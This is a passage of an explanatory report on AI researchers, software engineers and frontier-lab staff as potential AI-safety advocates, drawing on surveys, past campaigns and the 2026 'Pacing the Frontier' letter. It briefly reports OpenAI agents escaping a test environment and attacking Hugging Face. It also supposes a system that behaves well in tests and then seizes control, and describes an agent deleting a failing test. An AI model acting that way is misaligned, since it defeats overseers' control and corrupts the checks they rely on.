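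Field also ran an experiment, which gives better evidence of causation. After rating the nine statements, each respondent read one of four short texts, randomly assigned, and then rated the statements again. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED news article about AI misuse. The WIRED article, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, served as the comparison.

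Answers moved slightly towards concern after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that researchers hold settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people may fail to control, and that new arguments don't easily change their minds. His experiment is too small to establish that, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have been visible. Reading for less than five minutes is also a mild treatment. Months of discussion with colleagues might do more, but nobody has tested that in a randomized experiment on researchers.

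### What worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), social scientists at University College London (UCL), wanted to know whether public debate about AI reflects what ordinary researchers think. They emailed a random selection of 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint repository arXiv since 2020. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The first results appeared in March 2025 in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* followed in March 2026.

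The analysis covers 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Of these 4,260, 3,718 answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was a more common answer than either alignment and control (4.0%) or existential risk (3.4%, or about 126 people).

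These figures depend on how the team sorted the answers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that the team member who did most of the sorting used subjective judgement, after automated methods had worked poorly. The "eventual disempowerment" of humans was a separate category (1.0%), although the usual definition of existential risk includes it. The categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) also contain some worries about existential risk. All five categories add up to 12%, but the true total is probably lower because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have had catastrophes in mind, such as an engineered pandemic, but Karanam notes that few respondents specified what kind of misuse they meant.

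Even 12% would be a small minority. The proportion of people most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

Expectations about AGI made more difference. Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, about 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of believers and 10% of non-believers. Believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. An advocate who convinces a colleague that AGI is coming may therefore make her more enthusiastic rather than more cautious.

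O'Donovan and colleagues offer a sociological reason to doubt that closeness to a technology produces alarm. Earlier research on other technologies found that the people nearest to the work were less certain about it than people one step away, and the team believes their survey results fit this pattern. They found a wide range of opinion, but they did not compare researchers at different distances from the most advanced models, so the survey can't show that certainty grows with distance.

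### The chance of extinction

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it asked 352 researchers about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better than people. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that this effect would be extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example.

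The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, every respondent received the old question and one of three new ones. One group estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity (median 5%). A second group estimated the chance of that outcome resulting from people's failure to control advanced AI (median 10%), and a third group estimated the chance of it happening within 100 years (median 5%).

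The 10% is odd because extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result shows how unsure researchers are of these numbers. Grace acknowledges that researchers' forecasts are often inconsistent and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

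AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and their mean was 18%. Concern may have grown, but a smaller share of those invited took part this time, so the change could also be due to who answered.

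| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | October 2023 | June to July 2024 | December 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors at six AI venues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | Authors at top AI venues |
| Share who responded | 15% | 7.6% | About 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 | 1,580 |
| What they had to give | A probability of extinction or similar | Their greatest worry about AI | A probability of extinction or similar |
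| Result | Median of 5% (10% in one version) | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 10% |

The AI Impacts surveys are also a better test than Field's of whether knowledge and concern go together, because they are much larger. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. They had not necessarily read the safety literature, but if its arguments were as persuasive as their supporters believe, the difference ought to be bigger.

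Faster AI progress alone does not seem to have alarmed researchers much either. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, but their median estimates of the probability of extinction did not change. Concern may still have risen slightly, because people who answer in round numbers such as 5% may need a large change of mind before they choose the next one up.

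### Why the questions give different pictures

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and be almost certain that it will fill elections with false information. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she would answer 5%. If the UCL team asked what worries her most, she might well answer misinformation. If every researcher answered as she did, the AI Impacts survey would report a median extinction risk of 5%, and the UCL survey would report that nobody was most worried about extinction. Both would be correct, because the 5% is the chance that a typical researcher assigns to extinction, whereas the 3.4% is a share of researchers.

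An open-ended question also produces different answers from a direct one. Respondents tend to mention what they have recently read about or dealt with at work, while a direct question makes them consider something they might never have raised. When AI Impacts listed eleven scenarios in 2023, including everyday harms, at least a third of participants thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern. Prompting people seems to bring out concern about almost any risk.

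Researchers who are hopeful about AI are often worried about it too. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. AI Impacts found that 68% of its respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another study that classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

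What researchers worry about most is probably a better guide to who might become an advocate than the probability they assign to extinction. People tend to give their spare time to the problem that bothers them most, and for nearly all these researchers that problem is not extinction. The probabilities are better evidence of who would listen, because a researcher who puts the risk at 5% has already accepted that the subject is serious, even if she will never campaign on it.

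### The dispute over methods

The two teams have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special access to the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the diversity and uncertainty in the field, and prevents respondents from describing the risks in their own terms. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint about links to effective altruism. Grace replied that she could hardly prevent an objection to who she was, and that she had written in detail about the arguments against expecting an AI catastrophe.

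The objection about forecasting is fair. However, half of the respondents in 2023 answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, so it is not quite accurate to describe the survey as fixated on extinction. AI Impacts also defends asking for guesses, saying that people often claimed nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

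Grace's criticism of the UCL survey is mainly about who answered. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey, and says the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure the bias from some kinds of people being less likely to reply. She also criticises it for leaving out 20% of the completed surveys and for a lack of transparency in how the survey population was chosen. She was writing about the 2025 report, and the later paper describes the selection in detail and explains that the team analysed only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent form.

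The gap in response rates is smaller than she suggests. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). The 4% counts only the people included in the analysis, whereas the 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who answered any question, so the comparable UCL figure is 7.6%. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates were 5.3% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. AI Impacts' response rate was still at least twice as high, probably in part because it offered respondents $50 and the UCL team offered nothing.

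AI Impacts has also done more to check for bias. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people who dismissed talk of catastrophe had less reason to ignore it. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the final page, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. The median was the same among people who had hardly thought about the subject, which is also reassuring. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their self-selected respondents are unlikely to represent all researchers, but do not estimate how much this matters.

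A more serious doubt about AI Impacts' results concerns how people estimate small probabilities. In a separate 2023 survey, people's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace answers that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That is reasonable, but repeating the experiment with AI researchers would answer the doubt better.

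On balance, the surveys suggest that many researchers take the possibility of catastrophe seriously but few put it first. The AI Impacts surveys are the stronger evidence for the former, and the UCL survey for the latter. Neither source supports the premise that people who understand the technology will become alarmed about it on their own.

### Which materials persuade researchers

In a project that began in March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. According to Field's summary, machine-learning researchers preferred materials written for a machine-learning audience, which tended to come from machine-learning researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. This preference does not show that such materials change minds. In Field's own experiment, readers rated the text by Russell,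 who wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four, but it did not measurably change their views.

Some safety specialists have reached a similar conclusion about their own side. *Big Picture AI Safety* summarises 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024. The mistakes interviewees most often attributed to their movement included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular and putting people off with strange or extreme views. The interviewer chose the interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion and did not claim that they were representative.

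Several readers whose comments Field collected disliked forecasts that extend a line on a graph, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". A researcher who thinks this way may respond better to an experiment in which a current system evades its supervisors than to an argument about a future system's goals.

More evidence of that kind came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. The surveys by Field, UCL and AI Impacts all took place earlier, so they can't show whether such incidents have changed researchers' minds. There is one hint that opinion has moved. Respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. In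 a newer survey, covered by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

Advocates could also start from views that researchers already hold. Two-thirds of those in the UCL survey agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Proposals to make companies liable for accidents, or to fund safety research outside industry, would fit those views, and researchers could support them without accepting a forecast about extinction.

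### What the KAIST boycott achieved

Researchers have sometimes acted on their concerns about AI. In the clearest case of academics putting pressure on other academics over its use, fifty researchers signed a boycott of KAIST in 2018 over autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. They were worried about one centre's work with Hanwha Systems, a leading South Korean arms company, but promised to end collaboration with the whole university.

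The signatories quickly got the public commitment they wanted, but it is harder to tell whether they changed what the centre did. Belfield writes that KAIST "clarified" its position, which could mean that it dropped a plan or that it never had one. The boycott also did not stop military AI elsewhere. When Belfield was writing, the wider campaign had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda but had not won a treaty banning them.

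Several conditions helped. The campaign against autonomous weapons had begun in 2013, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on the subject in 2015, so the fifty signatories already had colleagues who agreed with them. Zhang and colleagues later found that machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed working on such weapons, but were much less opposed to other military uses such as logistics. The demand was also narrow, and KAIST could meet it with a single statement. None of the signatories had to challenge their own employer. Finally, a university that wants to be part of international science cannot easily do without foreign partners.

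Academics would find it harder to pressure a frontier AI company, which has its own computers and research staff and can work without their goodwill. They do teach many of the people these companies hire, and could advise students against working there or refuse to take part in joint projects. But students who joined such a boycott would have to give up well-paid jobs, and no demand about advanced AI yet has the near-unanimous support that the demand about autonomous weapons had.

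The best-known collective statement on existential risk, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, asked for much less. Its single sentence calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it, as did leaders of several frontier companies. The statement was meant to make the concern easier to voice in public, and it did. But it committed the signatories to nothing, and a company could agree with all of it without changing what it did.

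### How the community measures up

Academic researchers do best on freedom to speak. A tenured professor can criticise an AI company without losing her job, and most academics have not signed the non-disclosure agreements that bind the companies' employees. Doctoral students, who may hope to work for these companies, are less free, as are laboratories that depend on the companies for money or computing power.

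Academic researchers are also credible, since most of them do not stand to gain from the sale of an AI product and the public generally trusts scientists. But they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, yet Hinton puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. A lawmaker can find an eminent academic to support either position. Belfield's framework predicts that a divided group will have less influence than a united one. Academics agree much more widely that safety research should have higher priority, so they would be more persuasive as a group if they asked for that.

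Academic researchers know how models work in general, but many do not know the arguments about advanced systems. They also lack access to the newest models before release, and some respondents to the UCL survey complained that the most advanced research no longer takes place in universities. Most accept that catastrophe deserves attention, but very few name it as their main worry.

Academics' main weakness is their limited leverage over frontier companies, but they have more over governments and their own profession. Academics were among the 52 members of the expert group whose work led to the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and the commissioner responsible indicated that regulation would build on that work. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, a strong majority of researchers wanted machine-learning institutions to review papers for potential harms before publication. Academics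 who organise conferences and edit journals could introduce such reviews, although companies could avoid them by not publishing.

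## Software engineers and other technology workers

Software engineers are by far the largest group in computing, and few of them have ever trained an AI model. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,905,400 US jobs in these occupations in 2025, with median pay of $134,040 a year. The bureau's *Union Members* (2026) reports about 6.5 million employees in all computer and mathematical occupations, which include data analysts and support staff. Global estimates are much rougher. Stinebrickner-Kauffman's *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* repeats a figure of about 30 million software engineers but warns readers to treat it with skepticism.

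Most American technology workers live outside Silicon Valley. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that they more often work in the back offices of insurers, banks and media companies, and that many have stagnant pay, temporary contracts and little say over their working conditions. Few probably know the literature on long-term AI safety. Gros and colleagues counted citations to it and found that even software engineering researchers almost never cited it.

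### Worries about jobs, code and control

Developers are using AI more but view it less favourably. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), the annual user survey from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, found that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and that 51% of professional developers used them daily. Tech Brew (2025) reports that favourable views fell from 70% to 60% in a year, while the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

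Developers who distrust the accuracy of AI tools do not necessarily fear losing control of AI. A developer who often corrects an AI tool's mistakes may conclude that AI is too weak to be dangerous. No recent survey seems to have asked ordinary developers about extinction or loss of control, as AI Impacts asked researchers, so it is unclear how many of them share that concern.

Technology workers' organising offers some indirect evidence of their concerns. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes disputes over severance pay at Oracle, the monitoring of employees at Meta and military contracts at Google DeepMind. *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (KQED, 2026) gives AI and immigration enforcement as new reasons to unionise, and profiles a Google product manager who kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza. Most of these disputes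 involve AI as a threat to jobs, privacy or civilians, and none of the workers' demands concerns a system escaping its developers' control.

An advocate could still appeal to the distrust of accuracy. Engineers who won't release untested code already accept that developers should have to show a system works before people depend on it. In the 1980s, computing professionals built a national campaign on that principle.

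### A missile shield nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Sensors would detect a Soviet launch, computers would distinguish thousands of warheads from decoys and track them, and weapons would destroy the warheads, all within minutes. The plan depended on software. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which had begun in 1981 as an e-mail discussion at a Xerox research centre in California, made the reliability of that software one of its main causes.

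The campaign's strongest argument came from David Parnas, a leading software engineering researcher who had long advised the US Navy. In 1985 the SDI office appointed him to a panel on battle-management computing that paid $1,000 a day. He resigned in June and explained why in eight short essays, which *American Scientist* published that autumn.

Parnas began by contrasting software with other engineered products. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be confident about fifteen, because a small change in load produces a small change in stress. But a program can work in one state and fail completely in a nearly identical one, and a large program has far too many states to test. In practice, programs become reliable as users run into errors and programmers correct them.

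That would not have been possible with SDI. Its programmers could not know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack, so the system's first real test would be an actual one, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix an error. Parnas did not think that better programming methods, AI or mathematical proof would solve this. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification anticipates what the enemy will do. He concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

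His former panel disagreed, reporting in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely coordinated parts, so that engineers could test each part and a failure would stay local. Parnas replied that the parts would still need to share information, and that dividing the system would not make it any easier to test the whole realistically. Other supporters cited the telephone network as a huge system that worked, but it had improved through decades of daily use, which SDI would not have. CPSR helped to organise a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced two members of the panel.

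The campaign changed the debate about SDI more than it changed the programme itself. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the system's software had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The government still kept funding SDI until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Critics had also attacked the programme's physics, its cost and its effect on arms control, so it is hard to say how much the argument about software contributed to its end.

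Parnas had expertise but almost no bargaining power. The SDI office lost only one consultant when he resigned, and it easily found other computer scientists to accept its funding. He later complained that some of them privately doubted the system would work. But he was hard to dismiss as a pacifist or an outsider, because he had worked on military software for years and had given up a well-paid position to speak out.

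Parnas's argument against SDI applies only partly to advanced AI. Companies can release a model gradually and correct its errors as users find them, which is how Parnas thought software became reliable. His argument applies best to irreversible failures, such as when a system behaves well in every test and seizes control only when it has a real opportunity. An engineer who accepted the argument would have reason to ask what test could rule out such a failure.

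### Project Maven

The 2018 campaign at Google had the opposite strengths. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March, and in April some 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, as Belfield recounts. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

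The signatories objected on moral grounds rather than arguing that the software would fail. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. They wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Their argument required no computing expertise, but Google listened because they were its own engineers, several had resigned, and at the time they could easily find other jobs.

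They won less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies. Google did promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it removed that promise from its principles in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026).

In August 2018, Google staff learned that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a protest letter warned that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted in Belfield). Employees have to organise again for each new contract, and their employer can wait for them to move on.

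By 2026 employers also had more to lose by refusing military work. When Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models, the US government designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered departments to stop using its chatbot. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work soon afterwards, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. In April, about 600 Google employees asked their company to refuse such work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the company's new AI contracts with the Pentagon. More staff had left by October, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

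The 2026 letter had about a fifth as many signatures as the 2018 letter, which may be part of the reason it failed. Google also had more to lose by agreeing to the letter's demands. In 2018 it gave up one contract, but in 2026 it could see that the government might punish a company for setting conditions.

### Refuse, join or build

Advocates of AI safety have asked software engineers for quite different things. *Convince programmers to refuse to work on risky AGI projects*, a LessWrong discussion from the early 2010s, proposed that they withhold their labour. Because an engineer may see only a small part of a project and hear only confident reassurance from managers, it suggested a confidential hotline for employees and guidelines for recognising unsafe projects. It also proposed an anonymous website where people could register their willingness to strike, so that nobody had to go first.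 A union devoted to technological safety could then demand that outside agencies inspect the work.

This call for advocacy had two weaknesses. First, it needed a large number of people. The proposer counted between 1.2 and 1.45 million programmers in the United States and hoped that half might already understand the risk, partly because LessWrong had received more than 10 million visits. But a small number of devoted readers can account for many visits. More seriously, the proposal assumed that programmers were in such demand that anyone who refused unsafe work could easily find another job.

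Other appeals aim to recruit engineers. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones (2021) asked good software engineers to apply to safety teams at Anthropic, where he worked, and at other organisations. He explained that safety researchers had begun to run experiments on real models, which required hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software. He judged candidates by whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He also asked candidates for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced answer.

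Jones estimated that an engineer who already knew the necessary mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study. That makes safety engineering a realistic move for many experienced programmers, though not for most of the profession. Commenters complained that "great" was a vague standard for engineers and asked why a company like Anthropic needed engineers who shared its concerns when talented people would want to work there anyway.

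Others have since widened the appeal to web developers, designers and product managers. These workers can, for example, build tools that record how a language model reached an answer, so that users can check each step instead of trusting the result. This appeal is also recruitment, and it suits people who would never pass Jones's test. But openings are limited. By 2026 organisers were encouraging people Meta had laid off to apply for AI safety jobs, while at least one safety organisation was turning away qualified applicants.

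The requests can conflict. The LessWrong proposal would have engineers refuse to help build a dangerous system, while Jones's advice might lead them to join a company that builds frontier models, in the hope of making those models safer. Advocates also need something to ask of the great majority of engineers, who will not change careers and will go on writing software for places like banks and hospitals.

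### Layoffs and machine-written code

Technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since the start of 2025, more than 150,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to Bansal. Several employers explicitly attributed the cuts to their greater focus on AI. In interviews with more than 25 engineers, managers and other technology workers in 2025, Stinebrickner-Kauffman found that most blamed interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic. A coding school told her that the job market was just as weak in finance, where some employers banned AI tools.

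Those interviews predate much of the change in how engineers work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who used AI agents at work every day rose from 14% in its 2025 survey to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, such as finding and repairing a bug.) The two groups of respondents may differ, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

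Employment in computer and mathematical occupations grew by about 5% between 2024 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although a government shutdown and revised population estimates make the two years hard to compare. The bureau expects jobs for software developers and testers to grow by 10% in the decade to 2035. Well-known companies can lay off workers while other employers hire, and an engineer who loses a job at Meta may find a lower-paid one at an insurer.

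Even without mass unemployment, AI agents weaken strikes by making strikers easier to replace. In 2018, a walkout by a team of programmers would soon have stopped new features and delayed repairs. Now a few senior engineers supervising agents could keep more of that work going. Employers who expect to need fewer programmers soon also have less reason to make concessions. One manager told Stinebrickner-Kauffman that AI was not yet making his team more productive, but that his superiors believed it soon would, and this belief had already changed whom they hired.

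Engineers have not all lost leverage equally. Several of her interviewees said that their companies had almost stopped hiring junior engineers, while experienced ones had become more valuable because they could spot problems in large blocks of AI-written code. A company that has dismissed half a team also depends more on the people who still understand the system. Senior engineers may therefore have kept most of their bargaining power, but there are fewer of them, and many in the United States lack the legal right to organise.

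Job insecurity also gives technology workers a stronger motive to organise. Emily Mazo, a researcher at Columbia University who studies collective action by technology workers, told Bansal that these workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and union member, said that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. He added that acting is riskier now because colleagues who could once have moved to another employer no longer have that option.

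### What unions and professional bodies can do

Far more technology workers express interest in joining a union than belong to one. LeadDev reported that 67% of 1,900 technology employees surveyed in August 2024 by Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, said they would be likely to join. In 2025, 3.7% of employees in computer and mathematical occupations, about 239,000 people, belonged to a union, the same rate as in 2024. Mazo's figure of just under 6% for the technology industry matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' rate for the entire private sector, so it probably overstates membership in computing.

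Pay is another obstacle to union organising. Across the American workforce, union members earn more than other employees, but in computing the median full-time member earns $1,665 a week and the median non-member $2,045. That doesn't mean unions reduce pay, because many members probably work for governments and universities, which pay programmers less than technology companies do. But organisers in computing can't use the usual argument for joining, that members earn more.

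Much of the recent activity has taken place without a recognised union. Accounts by Belfield, The Irish Times, Collins and Bansal allow a rough comparison of five campaigns.

| Campaign | Who took part | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2018 | About 3,000 signatories | Cancel Project Maven | Google did not renew the contract |
| Google, November 2018 | 20,000 people in a one-day walkout | Act on sexual harassment | Helped to end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff |
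| Google, April 2026 | More than 560 signatories | Refuse classified military work | New Pentagon contracts followed |
| Oracle, April 2026 | More than 600 laid-off employees | Better severance terms | Oracle would accept only individual letters, and nothing changed |
| Meta, May 2026 | More than 1,600 signatories | Oppose the use of staff computer activity to train AI | Staff may pause collection for up to 30 minutes at a time |

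Both clear successes date from 2018, when engineers had plenty of other offers. This fits the idea that the labour market made the difference, although five campaigns that attracted press attention aren't enough to prove it. The Oracle workers had the least to bargain with, because they had already lost their jobs and could not threaten to stop work. The 2018 walkout was also by far the largest action, and it included some of the contract and temporary workers who made up more than half of Google's workforce, according to Logic.

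Unions put other demands ahead of AI safety. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees formed in 2021, is campaigning for voluntary exit packages, an end to quotas for performance ratings and protection for workers on visas. Freedman told Bansal that the union could make "more powerful demands" once members felt secure about their jobs. American labour law also favours these priorities, because it obliges employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but generally not over what they build or whom they sell to. A safety demand is more likely to succeed if it also concerns working conditions, such as protection for an engineer who refuses to release a system that has failed its tests. Mazo goes further and suggests giving elected worker representatives seats on company boards.

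Professional bodies can comment on products but have little power over employers. The largest, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), took a position on reliability before Parnas resigned. In October 1984 its council passed a resolution warning that computer systems "can and do fail", and that this mattered most where failure would put the public at extreme risk. The resolution included weapons and defence systems among its examples but did not oppose SDI. It led to a long-running online forum on computer risks, where engineers still collect and discuss failures.

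Under the ACM's code of ethics, revised in 2018, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems, and may have to blow the whistle if managers fail to act on a danger. An engineer who objects to a release can cite the code, which is easier than defending a purely personal opinion. But programmers don't have to join the ACM, and it can't reinstate a member who loses her job. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which was willing to campaign, closed in 2013.

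### Prospects for advocacy

Most software engineers understand AI and its risks better than the public but less well than academic researchers. They know from experience that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, but many have never studied how an AI model works or heard the arguments about losing control of one. Daily work with AI agents may teach them some of this. An engineer who has watched an agent delete a failing test instead of fixing the program has seen an AI system pursue the wrong goal, even if she doesn't know the term "alignment".

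Technology workers mostly worry about things other than extinction, so an advocate would do better to begin with unreliable code, surveillance or job losses. But a union that wins job guarantees may lose interest in AI, and rules that protect programmers from automation would not necessarily make an advanced system any safer. Demands for independent testing before release, or for a person's approval before an agent takes an irreversible action, would address both workers' concerns and fears of extinction.

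Few of these engineers can affect how frontier companies train their models, but they have more influence over how other organisations use those models. A bank's engineers, for example, help decide which systems an AI agent can reach, what it may do without permission and whether anyone can shut it off quickly. They can argue for strict limits as part of their ordinary work, without a petition or a strike. If enough large customers wanted evidence of safety before buying, AI companies would have a commercial reason to provide it. So far, nobody has shown that engineers' preferences have produced such pressure.

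Outsiders are likely to believe an engineer who describes a fault in a system she knows well. Parnas was persuasive because he kept to a question on which he was an authority. A web developer who predicts human extinction lacks comparable authority, and a programmer who warns about AI while her own job is at risk may seem to be protecting her salary.

How freely technology workers can speak depends on their employer. An engineer at an insurer can usually criticise OpenAI in public without upsetting her managers, unless her company works closely with it. Criticising her own employer is much riskier. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud service and opposed its use by the Israeli military, told In These Times that the company dismissed him the day after he organised a vigil on its campus in October 2024.

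## Employees of frontier AI companies

Employees of frontier AI companies are closer than anyone else in computing to the decisions that safety advocates want to change. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed a public letter about the pace of AI development, but several of their bosses signed it too. Smaller disputes between employees and management are better evidence of how much power the employees have.

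### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same research faster. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It argues that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

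The signatories did not specify the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI. Wolfe suggests first making companies disclose more about how they train their most advanced models and use them internally, then building the capacity for international agreements that each side could verify.

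Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Zvi gave the total as 1,224 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later put it at 1,324 on his blog. Most signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and others at Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress*. Elon Musk's xAI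 was notably absent.

Many of the signatories were very senior, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask, whom Zvi quotes, compared the number of signatures from each of three companies with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
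|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

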